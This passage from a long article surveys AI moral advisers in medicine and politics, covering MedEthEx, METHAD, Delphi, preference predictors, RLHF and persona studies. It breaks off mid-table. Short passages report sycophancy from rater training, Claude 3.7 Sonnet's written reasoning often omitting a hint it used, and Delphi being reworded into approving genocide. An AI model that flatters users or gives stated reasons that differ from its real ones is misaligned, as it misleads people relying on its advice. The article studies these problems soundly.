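# AI moral advisers in medicine and politics: machine ethics, institutional authority and safeguards

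## What an AI moral adviser is, and whom it would advise

An AI moral adviser is a computer system that recommends a course of action on moral grounds, or helps a person reason towards one, while a human formally makes the decision. The idea took shape in the 2010s, when philosophers began to ask whether software could compensate for weaknesses in human moral judgment, such as overlooking relevant facts, being swayed by prejudice and acting against sincerely held principles. Such advisers remained mostly theoretical for some years. Now anyone can type a dilemma into a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large bodies of text, and get back an opinion with reasons. Hospitals and governments have a particular stake in this because both face decisions in which values conflict and lives may depend on the outcome, and both already employ people to advise on them.

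### Machine ethics and Moor's distinction

An AI moral adviser belongs to machine ethics, the field that tries to build systems that can represent, apply or reason about moral considerations. Some definitions of the field are wider. Anderson and Anderson's 2007 definition, quoted in *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020), includes all "consequences of machine behavior towards human users and other machines", so it covers a car's brakes as well as a chatbot.

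An often-cited map of the field comes from the philosopher James Moor, who sorted machines by the way ethics enters into their operation. The weakest category in Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) is the ethical impact agent, which is any machine that does good or harm, down to a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The other three matter more here:

- An **implicit ethical agent** has moral considerations built into its design, typically as safety or security features. Moor's examples are the cockpit alarm that warns a pilot of the ground and the cash machine that has to pay out the right amount.
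- An **explicit ethical agent** processes ethical information about many kinds of situation and works out what someone should do, including when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics".
- A **full ethical agent** makes such judgments too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). A normal adult human is the standard example.

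A moral adviser is closest to the explicit agent. It needs more than a fixed safety reflex, which is no help in cases its designers did not foresee, but people can use its advice without first settling whether it is conscious. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that the validity of the reasoning behind advice does not depend on its source, so a system can produce valid moral advice without being an ethical agent. That seems right for advice that comes with its reasons, but the source still matters when the user gets only a verdict and has no reasoning to check.

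LLMs fit Moor's scheme a little awkwardly. He was writing when explicit agents were still science fiction, and engineers have since built several kinds, from hand-written rule systems to LLMs. An LLM need not contain any programmed list of principles, yet it will apply fairness or loyalty to a situation nobody has described before. An earlier version of the scheme, in Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), fits LLMs better. It requires only that an explicit agent have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, a looser test that a chatbot meets. Moor adds that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree.

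The abbreviation AMA has different meanings in this literature. It stands for "artificial moral agent" in the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), "artificial moral assistant" in Galatolo and Rappuoli's paper, and "artificial moral advisor" in most of the philosophy discussed below. Claims about one do not necessarily apply to the others.

### Three neighbours of the adviser

Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, distinguish an adviser, which supports a person's ethical reasoning without making the decision, from an artificial moral agent, which acts on its own judgment. The two may run identical software. Moor imagines a robotic decision-maker that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to choose whom to help first. If the same program only proposes an order to a relief coordinator, it is an adviser. Moor also explains why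 one might limit even a very good machine to advising, since competence does not settle who ought to decide. A woman could reasonably prefer to choose her next meal herself, even if a machine might choose it well.

Tools that supply only facts can be hard to distinguish from moral advisers. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts from a restaurant app that gathers information about a city, models it, and returns places that are near, cheap and decent. If the app must also check that any meat comes from non-intensive farms, it performs the same operations but becomes a rudimentary moral adviser, because one of its criteria is now moral. A survival estimate or a map of infections has no such criterion and is only factual. The difference is easy to miss when a tool has a moral criterion that nobody has labelled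 as one. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of IBM's Watson, which recommended cancer treatments solely to maximise disease-free survival and so could not take account of what else a patient valued. Watson passed for a medical tool, but its criterion was an answer to a moral question.

In hospitals, the tool most easily mistaken for a moral adviser is the preference predictor. When an adult patient cannot decide, a surrogate, often the next of kin, usually decides instead. In many countries the surrogate must use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) splits this standard into the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if able to, and the moral claim that the ethical choice is to do what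 the answer indicates. A preference predictor addresses only the counterfactual question.

The original proposal, by Annette Rid and David Wendler, would match a patient's demographic profile against large surveys of treatment preferences. A newer, personalised version would fine-tune an LLM on the patient's own writings and statements. Such tools could meet a real need, since Wilkinson and his co-authors cite a systematic review in which surrogates got patients' end-of-life preferences wrong in a third or more of cases. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that an early prototype by another group reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, which matches or exceeds typical estimates for human surrogates. The literature is small, and Savulescu is an author of both these papers and of the 2017 adviser proposal.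 Marchegiani (2026), however, argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient left relevant evidence, people can read it directly and with more context, and that if the patient left none, the model at best falls back on what similar people tend to want. Even a perfect predictor would leave the moral claim unsettled, because it could not determine whether a family should honour a wish that rested on a mistake about the illness.

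### Verdicts, considerations and questions

Moral advice comes in at least three kinds, which differ in how much of the weighing they leave to the person advised.

A *verdict* names the option to take. In Giubilini and Savulescu's design, the user first declares some values, or answers questions from which the software infers them. The software then gathers the facts and returns the option that best fits those values, with the other options ranked below it if the user wishes. Each verdict is therefore conditional on the user's principles. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that some principles must be off limits. Galatolo and colleagues reply that drawing that limit is itself a moral stance, and they also worry that such an adviser would be an echo chamber, since it could only hold people to views they already had. Other designs, which the literature calls "exhaustive", have the machine judge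 what is right regardless of the user's principles, so somebody must pick the correct moral theory in advance.

Advice can instead set out *considerations*, the points for and against each option, and leave the weighing to the user. Galatolo and Rappuoli's paper describes how a system might produce them. The system would first list the actions that would respond to the problem and estimate the likely consequences of each. It would then work out what abstract values such as loyalty require in the situation, because a fixed rule like "do not lie" has exceptions. Finally, it would check the consequences of every action against those requirements and show the whole chain of reasoning.

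The third kind consists of *questions*. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* proposes SocrAI, a chatbot named after Socrates that would use continuous questioning to train users to test moral beliefs for factual support, clear concepts and sound logic. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai's *Rage against the authority machines* (2024) favours this approach and gives sample prompts that ask users why they think something, what they mean by a word, and whether they are aware that two of their claims contradict each other.

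The grammar of a piece of advice is a poor guide to which kind it is. Landes and his co-authors point out that "are you *sure* you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is phrased as a question but works as a verdict, while a flat assertion can set people thinking if they treat it as something to argue with. A list of considerations can also steer people through what it leaves out. A chatbot may mix all three kinds in one reply, so it is better to think of them as parts of advice than as types of product.

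### Ethics committees and the four principles

Long before chatbots, hospitals had moral advisers in the form of ethics committees, which advise staff, patients and families on morally contested care. A committee typically includes doctors, nurses and others such as lawyers, chaplains, ethicists and lay members. A member of the treating team usually requests its advice, though many hospitals also take requests from patients and relatives. In an ethics consultation, the committee, or one ethicist acting for it, establishes the facts, talks to the people involved and gives a recommendation. The recommendation is normally advisory. The doctor stays responsible for treatment, and the patient or surrogate can still refuse that treatment. The best-known exception is Texas, where a committee's agreement can protect a doctor who, after a waiting period, withdraws life support against the family's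 wishes.

Research ethics committees review plans for scientific studies, and a study that needs their approval cannot start without it. The chair of one such committee, writing in The Conversation, thinks AI could help with this work soon, since it is largely reading documents that run to hundreds of pages. Hospital ethics committees, by contrast, draw on experience with patients, lawyers' input and a general sense of cultural norms, and the chair finds it hard to see how anyone would feed that into an algorithm.

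Human consultants disagree about which kind of advice to give. *Who am I to Say?* (Frush and Curlin, 2026) reports that clinical ethicists now largely keep their own moral judgments out of their advice and act as negotiators between the parties, and it argues that they should be trained to give directive counsel again. So anyone who asks whether a machine should give verdicts is raising a question that the profession has not settled for its own members.

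Much of this work relies on a scheme of four principles from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. *Autonomy* requires respect for the choices of people able to make them. *Beneficence* requires doing the patient good, and *nonmaleficence* requires not doing harm. *Justice* concerns the fair distribution of benefits, burdens and scarce resources. No principle automatically outranks the others. Liu and colleagues give the example of a patient whose capacity to decide is in doubt and who refuses an obviously beneficial treatment, so that autonomy conflicts with beneficence. The committee then has to specify what each principle means in that case and weigh the results. The scheme provides a shared vocabulary and a checklist but no formula for the weighing, which is the part people mostly want advice on.

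### Where politicians get moral advice

Politicians have no single equivalent of the hospital committee, but many countries have a national ethics council. This is a permanent body of scholars and public figures that publishes opinions on questions such as embryo research or end-of-life care. France set up the first in 1983. Governments may ask for an opinion and are free to ignore it. In November 2020 the German Ethics Council, together with the country's vaccination committee and its national academy of sciences, published principles for distributing the first Covid-19 vaccines.

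Most day-to-day advice in politics comes from civil servants and party advisers. Civil servants write papers that set out options with their costs, legal risks and effects on different groups. Officials in many systems must stay neutral between parties, so the moral judgments tend to be implicit in the analysis, for instance in the choice of what to count. Party advisers judge the same options by the party's values and its chances at the next election. On some questions of conscience, parties allow a *free vote*, in which they don't tell members how to vote. The British House of Commons held one on assisted dying in November 2024. A legislator in a free vote hears from constituents, churches, campaigners and colleagues, most of whom want a particular result.

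Giubilini and Savulescu also had policy-makers in mind. In their example, software would estimate the likely spread of a disease outbreak, then advise on the most effective measure that still met minimum ethical requirements, such as respect for privacy and autonomy under quarantine.

### Two illustrative cases

Both of the following cases are invented, as are all the figures in them.

A 74-year-old woman has had a severe stroke and has been unconscious on a ventilator for twelve days. If treatment continues, she will probably survive, but with severe disability and a small chance of speaking again. She left no advance directive (a written statement of treatment wishes). The review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never make one. Her daughter remembers her coming home from a nursing home visit and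 saying she would never want to live like that. Her son remembers how she fought through cancer, and he wants her to have every chance. The law gives the two equal standing, and the doctor in charge calls the ethics committee.

**The vaccine minister.** A health minister in a country of 20 million has two million doses of a new vaccine and expects no more for three months. People over 75 face the highest risk of death. Workers in food plants and public transport are each less likely to die, but they are poorer, cannot keep their distance from others, and spread the infection more. The minister has a week to decide the order of vaccination and will have to defend it in parliament.

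| Output | The ventilated patient | The vaccine minister |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | Of patients in this condition, 70% live for six months with continued ventilation; 10% speak again. | Doses for the over-75s avert about 4,000 deaths in three months; doses for the workers avert about 2,500, with wide uncertainty. |
| Prediction | Her letters and survey data suggest a 65% chance that she would have refused further ventilation. | Polls suggest that six in ten adults would put the oldest first. |
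| Verdict | Withdraw the ventilator and give comfort care. | Vaccinate the over-75s first, then the workers. |
| Considerations | Her nursing home remark bears on autonomy, but she made it in good health and about someone else. Continuing keeps open a small chance of recovery at the price of burdensome treatment. A time-limited trial is a third option. | Saving the most lives favours the old. Saving the most years of life may favour the workers, who also run their risk on everyone's behalf. |
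| Questions | Are you describing what she would want, or what you could bear? What would change your mind? | Would you defend this order to a bus driver's widow? If deaths are what counts, why does your draft mention the economy? |

Conditional verdicts also raise a difficulty in these cases. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser takes its values from the user, which works well enough for somebody choosing a restaurant. At the bedside, the daughter and the son may well each get their own answer back if the adviser is set up with their values, but substituted judgment requires the values of the patient, who cannot enter them. The minister can enter her values, but she decides for 20 million people who hold different ones, and hers have no special claim. In both cases somebody has to choose whose values to enter before the system produces anything, and that choice may affect the verdict more than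 any reasoning the machine does afterwards.

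## How machines are made to give ethical advice

Designers have introduced values into AI moral advisers at different stages. Early projects wrote an ethical theory into the code or had ethicists label a few dozen cases. Later ones collected judgments from thousands of strangers. Current chatbots learn patterns of moral judgment from general text, and their developers then correct the result. The purpose-built systems have fallen out of use because people now take their dilemmas to general LLMs. They are still worth studying because a reader can trace by hand how they get from input to verdict, and because they ran into problems that persist.

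### Rules learned from cases

The most direct method is to program a machine with an ethical theory. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. The user lists everyone an action would affect, then estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each would feel (from 2 to −2) and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products. An action that would very likely please one person somewhat (1 × 0.8) but is somewhat likely to upset another badly (−2 × 0.5) scores −0.2. The arithmetic is impartial, but the theory can justify killing one person to save five, and most ethicists reject it for reasons like this.

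Anderson and colleagues therefore turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, each of which binds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross gave no procedure, beyond consulting intuition, for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The team tried to extract one from cases on which ethicists already agreed.

The resulting adviser, MedEthEx, handles one kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The user scores both actions on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation of the duty to +2 for full satisfaction. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of internal obstacles such as pain or irrational fear. Accepting a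 fully autonomous refusal scores +2 on autonomy, and accepting any other refusal scores +1. Trying again always scores −1. The program then subtracts one action's scores from the other's.

The training set consisted of four cases. Each difference in the table is the correct action's score minus the other action's score.

| Refusal | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
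| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that offers a few more months, by a man who has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

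Swapping the two actions in each case gave the program four examples of wrong answers as well. It then used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for conditions that hold in every right example and in no wrong one. An action came out as preferable if its lead over the other action met any one of these conditions (a negative lead means that it may fall behind by that much):

1. autonomy at least 3;
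2. nonmaleficence at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
3. nonmaleficence at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
4. beneficence at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under the rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would let the patient come to any harm or miss a large improvement in quality of life. The dilemma allows 18 combinations of scores, and the rule favours accepting the refusal in 11 and challenging it in 7.

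Suppose a patient refuses antibiotics for an infected leg because a friend has wrongly told him that they cause infertility. Trying again to change his mind scores +2 on nonmaleficence, +1 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy, while accepting his refusal scores −2, −1 and +1. Trying again leads by 4 on nonmaleficence and 2 on beneficence and trails by 2 on autonomy, which meets the third condition. If he instead refuses out of settled conviction, accepting scores +2 on autonomy and trying again trails by 3. No condition then allows trying again to win, and the first favours accepting, however severe the harm. The verdict therefore depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which the health worker has to judge before the program runs. In a real dispute, people may well disagree on this point.

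A simpler design would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. Anderson and colleagues thought that such weights could not express how duties interact, and their training cases support this. If the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are *n*, *b* and *a*, the chemotherapy case requires 2*n* + 2*b* to exceed 2*a*, so *n* + *b* must be greater than *a*. The religious refusal requires 3*a* to exceed 4*n* + 4*b*, so *n* + *b* must be less than three quarters of *a*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. A weighted sum is poorly suited to representing a fully autonomous refusal, which works as a veto here.

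The values in MedEthEx come from very few people. The designers chose the duties and the scale, and the right answers came from the intuitions of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and of the project's own ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect a general consensus. The scores a user enters also reflect that user's judgment. The stated reason for a verdict is the real one, because it is the condition that produced the answer. But some conditions go beyond the evidence. The second also covers scores lower than those of the case that prompted it, on the assumption that such cases are fine until a counterexample turns up.

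MedEthEx could not advise on the ventilated patient, who cannot refuse treatment, or on the vaccine minister. A later version added a second scenario, reminding patients to take their medication, but this is still far from the cases an ethics committee handles.

### A weighted map of principles

METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor) was more ambitious. Lukas Meier, Alice Hein and colleagues presented it in 2022 as a proof of concept for a wide range of clinical dilemmas. It outputs a number from 0 (strongly against an intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour). In *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (2023), Meier and Hein describe its aim modestly, as replicating what ethics committees typically recommend.

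The system is a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network in which every node has a meaning that people can read. Some nodes stand for facts of the case, such as whether the patient has the capacity to decide, others for principles such as autonomy, and one for the recommendation. Each link carries a weight between −1 and +1. A positive weight means that more of the first thing leads to more of the second, and a negative weight means that it leads to less. The map is "fuzzy" because a node can be true to a degree. The standard update rule, as Felix, Nápoles and colleagues (2017), in *A Review on Methods and Software for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, give it, is

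$$A_i(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ji}\,A_j(t)\Big), \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(x-h)}}$$

*A<sub>i</sub>(t)* is the value of node *i* at step *t*, and *w<sub>ji</sub>* is the weight of the link from node *j* to node *i*. The S-shaped function *f* maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, *λ* sets the curve's steepness, and *h* shifts it sideways.

A toy map with three nodes illustrates the rule, though METHAD's own settings may differ. The nodes are the expected gain from a treatment, the patient's informed refusal, and the recommendation to treat. The first two are facts, so their values are held fixed. Nothing feeds into them, and the bare rule would reset them to 0.5 at the first step. Suppose *λ* is 5, *h* is 0, the gain is 0.8 and the refusal is 1. If the link from gain has weight 0.9 and the link from refusal −0.6, the recommendation becomes *f*(0.72 − 0.6) = *f*(0.12),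 or about 0.65, which favours treating a patient who has refused. Strengthening the refusal link to −0.9 gives *f*(−0.18), or about 0.29, which is against treatment. The next step gives the same number, so the map has settled. But if the gain is 1, the largest possible value, the recommendation becomes *f*(0), which is exactly 0.5, and METHAD counts 0.5 and above as approval.

The real map has 21 nodes and 54 links, and values take several steps to travel from the facts through the principles to the output. Felix and colleagues note that some maps never settle and instead cycle or behave chaotically, so their output at the cut-off may be partly unreliable.

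The METHAD team fitted the weights with a *genetic algorithm* instead of setting them by hand. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights, runs each set on the training cases and measures how far the outputs are from the ethicists' verdicts. It combines the best sets into new ones, makes occasional random changes, and repeats the process until the results are good enough or stop improving. This procedure fits the weights to the verdicts without regard to what a node such as autonomy means. Tsimenidis (2021), writing about a related search method in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, warns that unconstrained training can alter a map until it no longer represents what it was supposed to model. Because METHAD's nodes have names, an ethicist can at least check whether the fitted links point the right way.

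A METHAD user describes a case through 20 parameters, which cover the patient's outlook without the intervention, the size and probability of gains and harms, and the patient's own preference between a longer life and a better one. If the patient cannot decide, METHAD follows the usual legal order, from an advance directive to a surrogate. If nobody knows the patient's wishes, it is meant to rely on benefit and harm alone. For the ventilated patient, the doctor would have to enter how well the surrogate knows her wishes, and so would first have to choose between the daughter's account and the son's. The vaccine minister could not use METHAD, because the team left out justice. They found no consensus on what makes a distribution fair, and did not want to build one country's health politics into the system.

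The training cases needed right answers. The team considered court judgments and opinion surveys, but rejected the first because courts weigh factors irrelevant to ethics, and the second because surveys could not convey the detail of a clinical case. They chose the kind of cases that come before ethics committees, and took them from published casebooks rather than their own hospital to reduce the influence of local habits. Where a book gave no solution, the team's ethicists supplied the one they thought a committee would most likely reach. This produced 69 cases. The team also trained the algorithm on versions of cases with one value changed, so that it could learn which facts mattered.

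METHAD's developers trained it on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits and averaging the results of ten trained models for each. On the training cases, METHAD's output fell on the same side as the ethicists' 92% of the time and differed from theirs by 0.11 on average. On the held-back cases, agreement fell to 75% and the average difference rose to 0.23. A coin toss would agree half the time, so METHAD had learned something. But each test used only 23 of the 69 cases, so one case more or less changes the score in a single test by about four percentage points.

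METHAD did worst when competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness declines a blood transfusion. In these cases, it rated treating patients against their will 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists did. Many training cases had paired large benefits with a recommendation to treat, and the algorithm had trouble learning that a refusal can override those benefits. This looks like the veto problem again. A map with intermediate nodes is more flexible than a plain sum, so better weights may well exist, but they have to be found in training. The team's remedy was to add more cases in which autonomy is decisive, which can work only if somebody notices the error first.

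In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) object that a system trained only on committees' verdicts can at best equal the committees. They contrast it with lung cancer detection software, which can outperform radiologists because its training includes scans in which doctors missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. Ethics has no such later test. They also found the training cases rather obvious. Weights that work for a routine emergency operation may not carry over to a child who faces three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. Both points seem right, but neither rules out a more modest use that Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept, which is to use such a system when there is no time to convene a committee.

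They are more positive about METHAD's visible weights. A committee that rejects the advice can see where it disagrees, perhaps because it would give beneficence more weight in this case, and can offer the patient that as a reason. METHAD's explanation is genuine because the displayed weights did produce the number, but it doesn't justify those weights, which were chosen because they reproduced the ethicists' answers.

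IEAI's *METHAD*, the project page of a Munich institute for AI ethics, lists the work as finished, but METHAD did not become a hospital product. The page also mentions tests of other techniques, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions.

### Learning from the crowd

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggested training a system on very large samples of ordinary people's judgments about short, simple cases, so that it could learn the patterns in those judgments and apply them to complex cases. Delphi, a language model built on roughly that principle, already existed. Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle had put it online in October 2021, and it gave short moral verdicts on whatever a visitor typed.

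The team built Delphi by taking a model already trained on general text and training it further on about 1.7 million examples, each pairing a described action or situation with a judgment such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". The examples came from existing research datasets. Crowd workers had made many of the judgments, and many of the situations came from online forums where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Delphi learned to respond to context in ways that would have taken a very long time to write out as rules. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing one to save your child to be okay, and killing one to please your child to be wrong. People who checked its verdicts on new examples for the team accepted about 92% of them.

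Visitors soon found that they could change Delphi's verdicts by rewording their questions. It approved even of genocide if the user added that it would make everybody happy. Delphi had learned which judgments usually accompany which phrases, and cheerful phrases usually accompany harmless acts. The team revised the system and stressed that it was a research prototype, not a source of advice.

Delphi's values came mainly from crowd workers, most of them in the United States, but the researchers also shaped the result by choosing the datasets and deciding how to combine conflicting answers. If six people in ten find something acceptable, a single verdict of "it's okay" hides the disagreement of the other four. Such a system describes moral opinion in one population at one time, and anyone who uses it as an adviser must also assume that this opinion is a good guide. Delphi also gave no reasons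 for users to examine when they disagreed. General LLMs now do what Delphi did and also give reasons.

### How a general LLM acquires its moral dispositions

Training gives general-purpose LLMs fairly stable tendencies to approve, object, hedge or console, even though nobody builds them as moral advisers.

The process starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, including sermons, court judgments, advice columns, philosophy papers and many arguments between people. To predict all of these, the model has to learn how people with incompatible views argue about right and wrong. The values at this stage are those of the people who wrote the text, weighted toward the languages most used online and the groups that write most there. Developers influence the mixture by deciding which sources to include or filter out,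 usually for reasons that have little to do with ethics.

Next comes training on human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer fits a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r* such that

$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A two-point lead therefore means an 88% chance that a rater prefers A. The LLM then answers many requests, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which brought this method to general assistants in 2022, relied on about 40 contractors who followed the company's written instructions.

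On contested questions, this procedure can amplify a majority view among raters without anyone having decided that it should. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that leans towards withdrawing the ventilator and 40% prefer one that leans towards continuing. The fitted scores differ by only about 0.4, but training that only maximises the score will push the model towards the majority's answer nearly every time, rather than six times in ten. Developers limit this by penalising the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, but the tendency remains. Raters may also prefer answers that take their side, and rewarding those answers is one source of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear.

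Developers have also begun to write down the values they want. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it. The developer trains the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, which replaces much of the human rating of harmful content. OpenAI has published a comparable document, the Model Spec, since 2024, and in January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer text in which it tries to explain its reasons to the model. Company staff write these documents, sometimes with outside advice. Anyone can read and criticise them, unlike the raters' preferences. However, they record only what the developer was aiming for, and the earlier stages of training still affect the model.

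### What prompts, frameworks and personas change

Anyone who deploys or uses an LLM can add values at the last step, in the prompt. A hospital might put its policy on life support into the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, and a user might ask for an answer based on the four principles. A prompt changes which of the perspectives learned in training are likely to appear in the reply, and it can supply facts and rules that the training never contained, all without altering the model's weights. This makes an LLM much easier to adapt than METHAD, which needed labelled cases and a new round of fitting, but the adaptation is less reliable because the model may follow an instruction in one reply and not in the next.

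An AI adviser can avoid relying on a single moral theory by applying several side by side, as BAIA, a proposed adviser for clinical ethics, does. In this kind of design, the model receives the same case several times, each time with instructions to reason from a different framework, such as the four principles, the consequences for everyone, or the obligations that arise within a family. A final step reports where the answers agree and where they conflict. For the ventilated patient, reasoning from autonomy might depend on her remark about the nursing home, reasoning from consequences on her small chance of speaking again, and reasoning from family obligations on whether her children could live with the decision. The doctor would see a disagreement that a single answer might have hidden.

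Somebody still has to make value choices when selecting the frameworks and deciding how to combine their answers. If the final step counts votes, adding a second version of utilitarianism gives that family of theories two votes. If the final step weighs the answers instead, the model does the weighing, still without a procedure for settling Ross's question of which duty is stronger. Agreement between the frameworks is weaker evidence than it looks, because one model with one set of trained dispositions wrote all the answers. The design is most useful when it shows the disagreement without trying to resolve it.

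Another option is to give the model a persona, which changes how it talks with the user more than which ethical theory it applies. The SocrAI proposal described earlier called for a chatbot that questions its users, and anyone can approximate one by giving an LLM a paragraph of instructions. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2026) compared four personas. A Socratic one asked probing questions and refused to give direct answers. A "guardian angel" offered empathy and reassurance, and a rational counsellor analysed costs, benefits and universal principles. The fourth, a "virtue exemplar", was instructed to combine the strengths of the other three as the situation required.

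Each persona was run on five LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and given six dilemmas. In one, a pregnant woman and her husband disagree about what to do after a diagnosis of Down syndrome. In another, a doctor has one organ and two patients who need it. A researcher played the user in three scripted turns, first presenting the dilemma, then resisting ("I just feel too terrible to decide"), and finally asking what the model would choose in the user's place. Coders rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including support for the user's autonomy, recognition of emotion and willingness to challenge.

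Wu and colleagues rank the virtue exemplar best overall, but only after multiplying each persona's average rating by a "balance score" that penalises uneven ratings. On the plain average of the six ratings, the Socratic persona came first with 5.95, followed by the guardian angel with 5.92, the virtue exemplar with 5.64 and the rational counsellor with 4.02. The virtue exemplar's instructions had asked for a balanced mixture, so its win mostly confirms that LLMs can follow such instructions. The best persona also varied with the problem. The guardian angel did well in medical crises, while the Socratic persona was better at prompting reflection in someone who felt that life had lost its meaning.

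The ratings provide little evidence about whether any of this helps people. No real users took part, and one researcher alone coded about 80% of the dialogues. The coders were not told which persona they were rating, but they could easily guess when a reply consisted entirely of questions. The scale also rewards neutrality, with top marks for withholding an opinion even when the user asks for one, and none of its six qualities is whether the advice was sound. Choosing a persona is also a value choice, because whoever writes the instructions decides whether a frightened patient gets comfort, analysis or questions.

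### Whether an LLM's stated reasons are its real ones

MedEthEx based each verdict on a condition that anyone could look up. An LLM generates its reasons as text, just as it generates its verdict, and a sensible explanation may have little to do with what determined the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to exam-style questions and selecting the cases in which a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. Newer models may do better or worse, and exam questions are not moral dilemmas. But the hints in a moral conversation are often stronger, since users tend to reveal which answer they want. An LLM might then recommend what the daughter wants and justify it entirely in terms of the patient's autonomy.

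Even so, a justification can be sound when it is not the real cause of the verdict, and the reader can assess it as an argument. But the reader cannot rely on it to predict how the model would decide the next case. Changing the facts is a partial check on whether the stated reason affected the verdict. If the reply cites the mother's remark after the nursing home visit as its reason, the doctor can present the case without the remark in a fresh conversation, and repeat both versions several times because answers vary from run to run. If the verdict stays the same without the remark, it probably rested on something else.

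## What would count as good moral advice, and how current systems measure up

A tester can check whether a fact affected an adviser's verdict by removing that fact from the case and asking again, but this does not show whether the verdict was good. Judging that requires a standard to compare the advice with, and in ethics it is hard to say what that standard should be.

### Why hard cases have no answer key

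Some moral questions have answers that nearly everyone accepts. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who has refused, and an adviser that recommends doing so has made a mistake. Such questions help catch an adviser's bad errors, but people rarely call an ethics committee about them. They want help with cases like that of the ventilated patient, where informed people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Even if the doctors continue treatment and she eventually speaks again, that doesn't settle whether they were right to continue.

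Consulting more experts does not settle which moral advice is correct. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks. MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers who contradicted each other, so at best it approximated one ethicist's opinion. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, an audit of the values in LLMs' medical advice, starts from the idea that good doctors work through such conflicts in light of each patient's values. If so, the right advice may also differ between patients with the same illness.

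Whether an LLM's moral advice counts as good depends heavily on the standard chosen, as an experiment about a donated kidney illustrates. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 LLMs from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families a case in which two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. In an earlier study with human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to Patient A. Seven of the LLMs were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models chose Patient A 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without it, and most of them left the decision to chance.

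In a companion version of the case, the models held a patient like Patient B about as responsible for the harmful behaviour as people did (4.43 out of 5, against 4.42). But they thought it more unfair than people did to let that behaviour decide who got the kidney (5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9). The models failed if the standard is public opinion, but most of them passed if the standard is that need alone should count. Hosseini and colleagues do not take a side, because there is no consensus on whether past behaviour should count. The models were answering as simulated study participants, so they might respond differently to a doctor who asks for advice.

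### Four partial standards

Without an answer key, testers rely on partial standards. Most of the research uses one of these four:

| Standard | What a good adviser does | What the standard misses |
|---|---|---|
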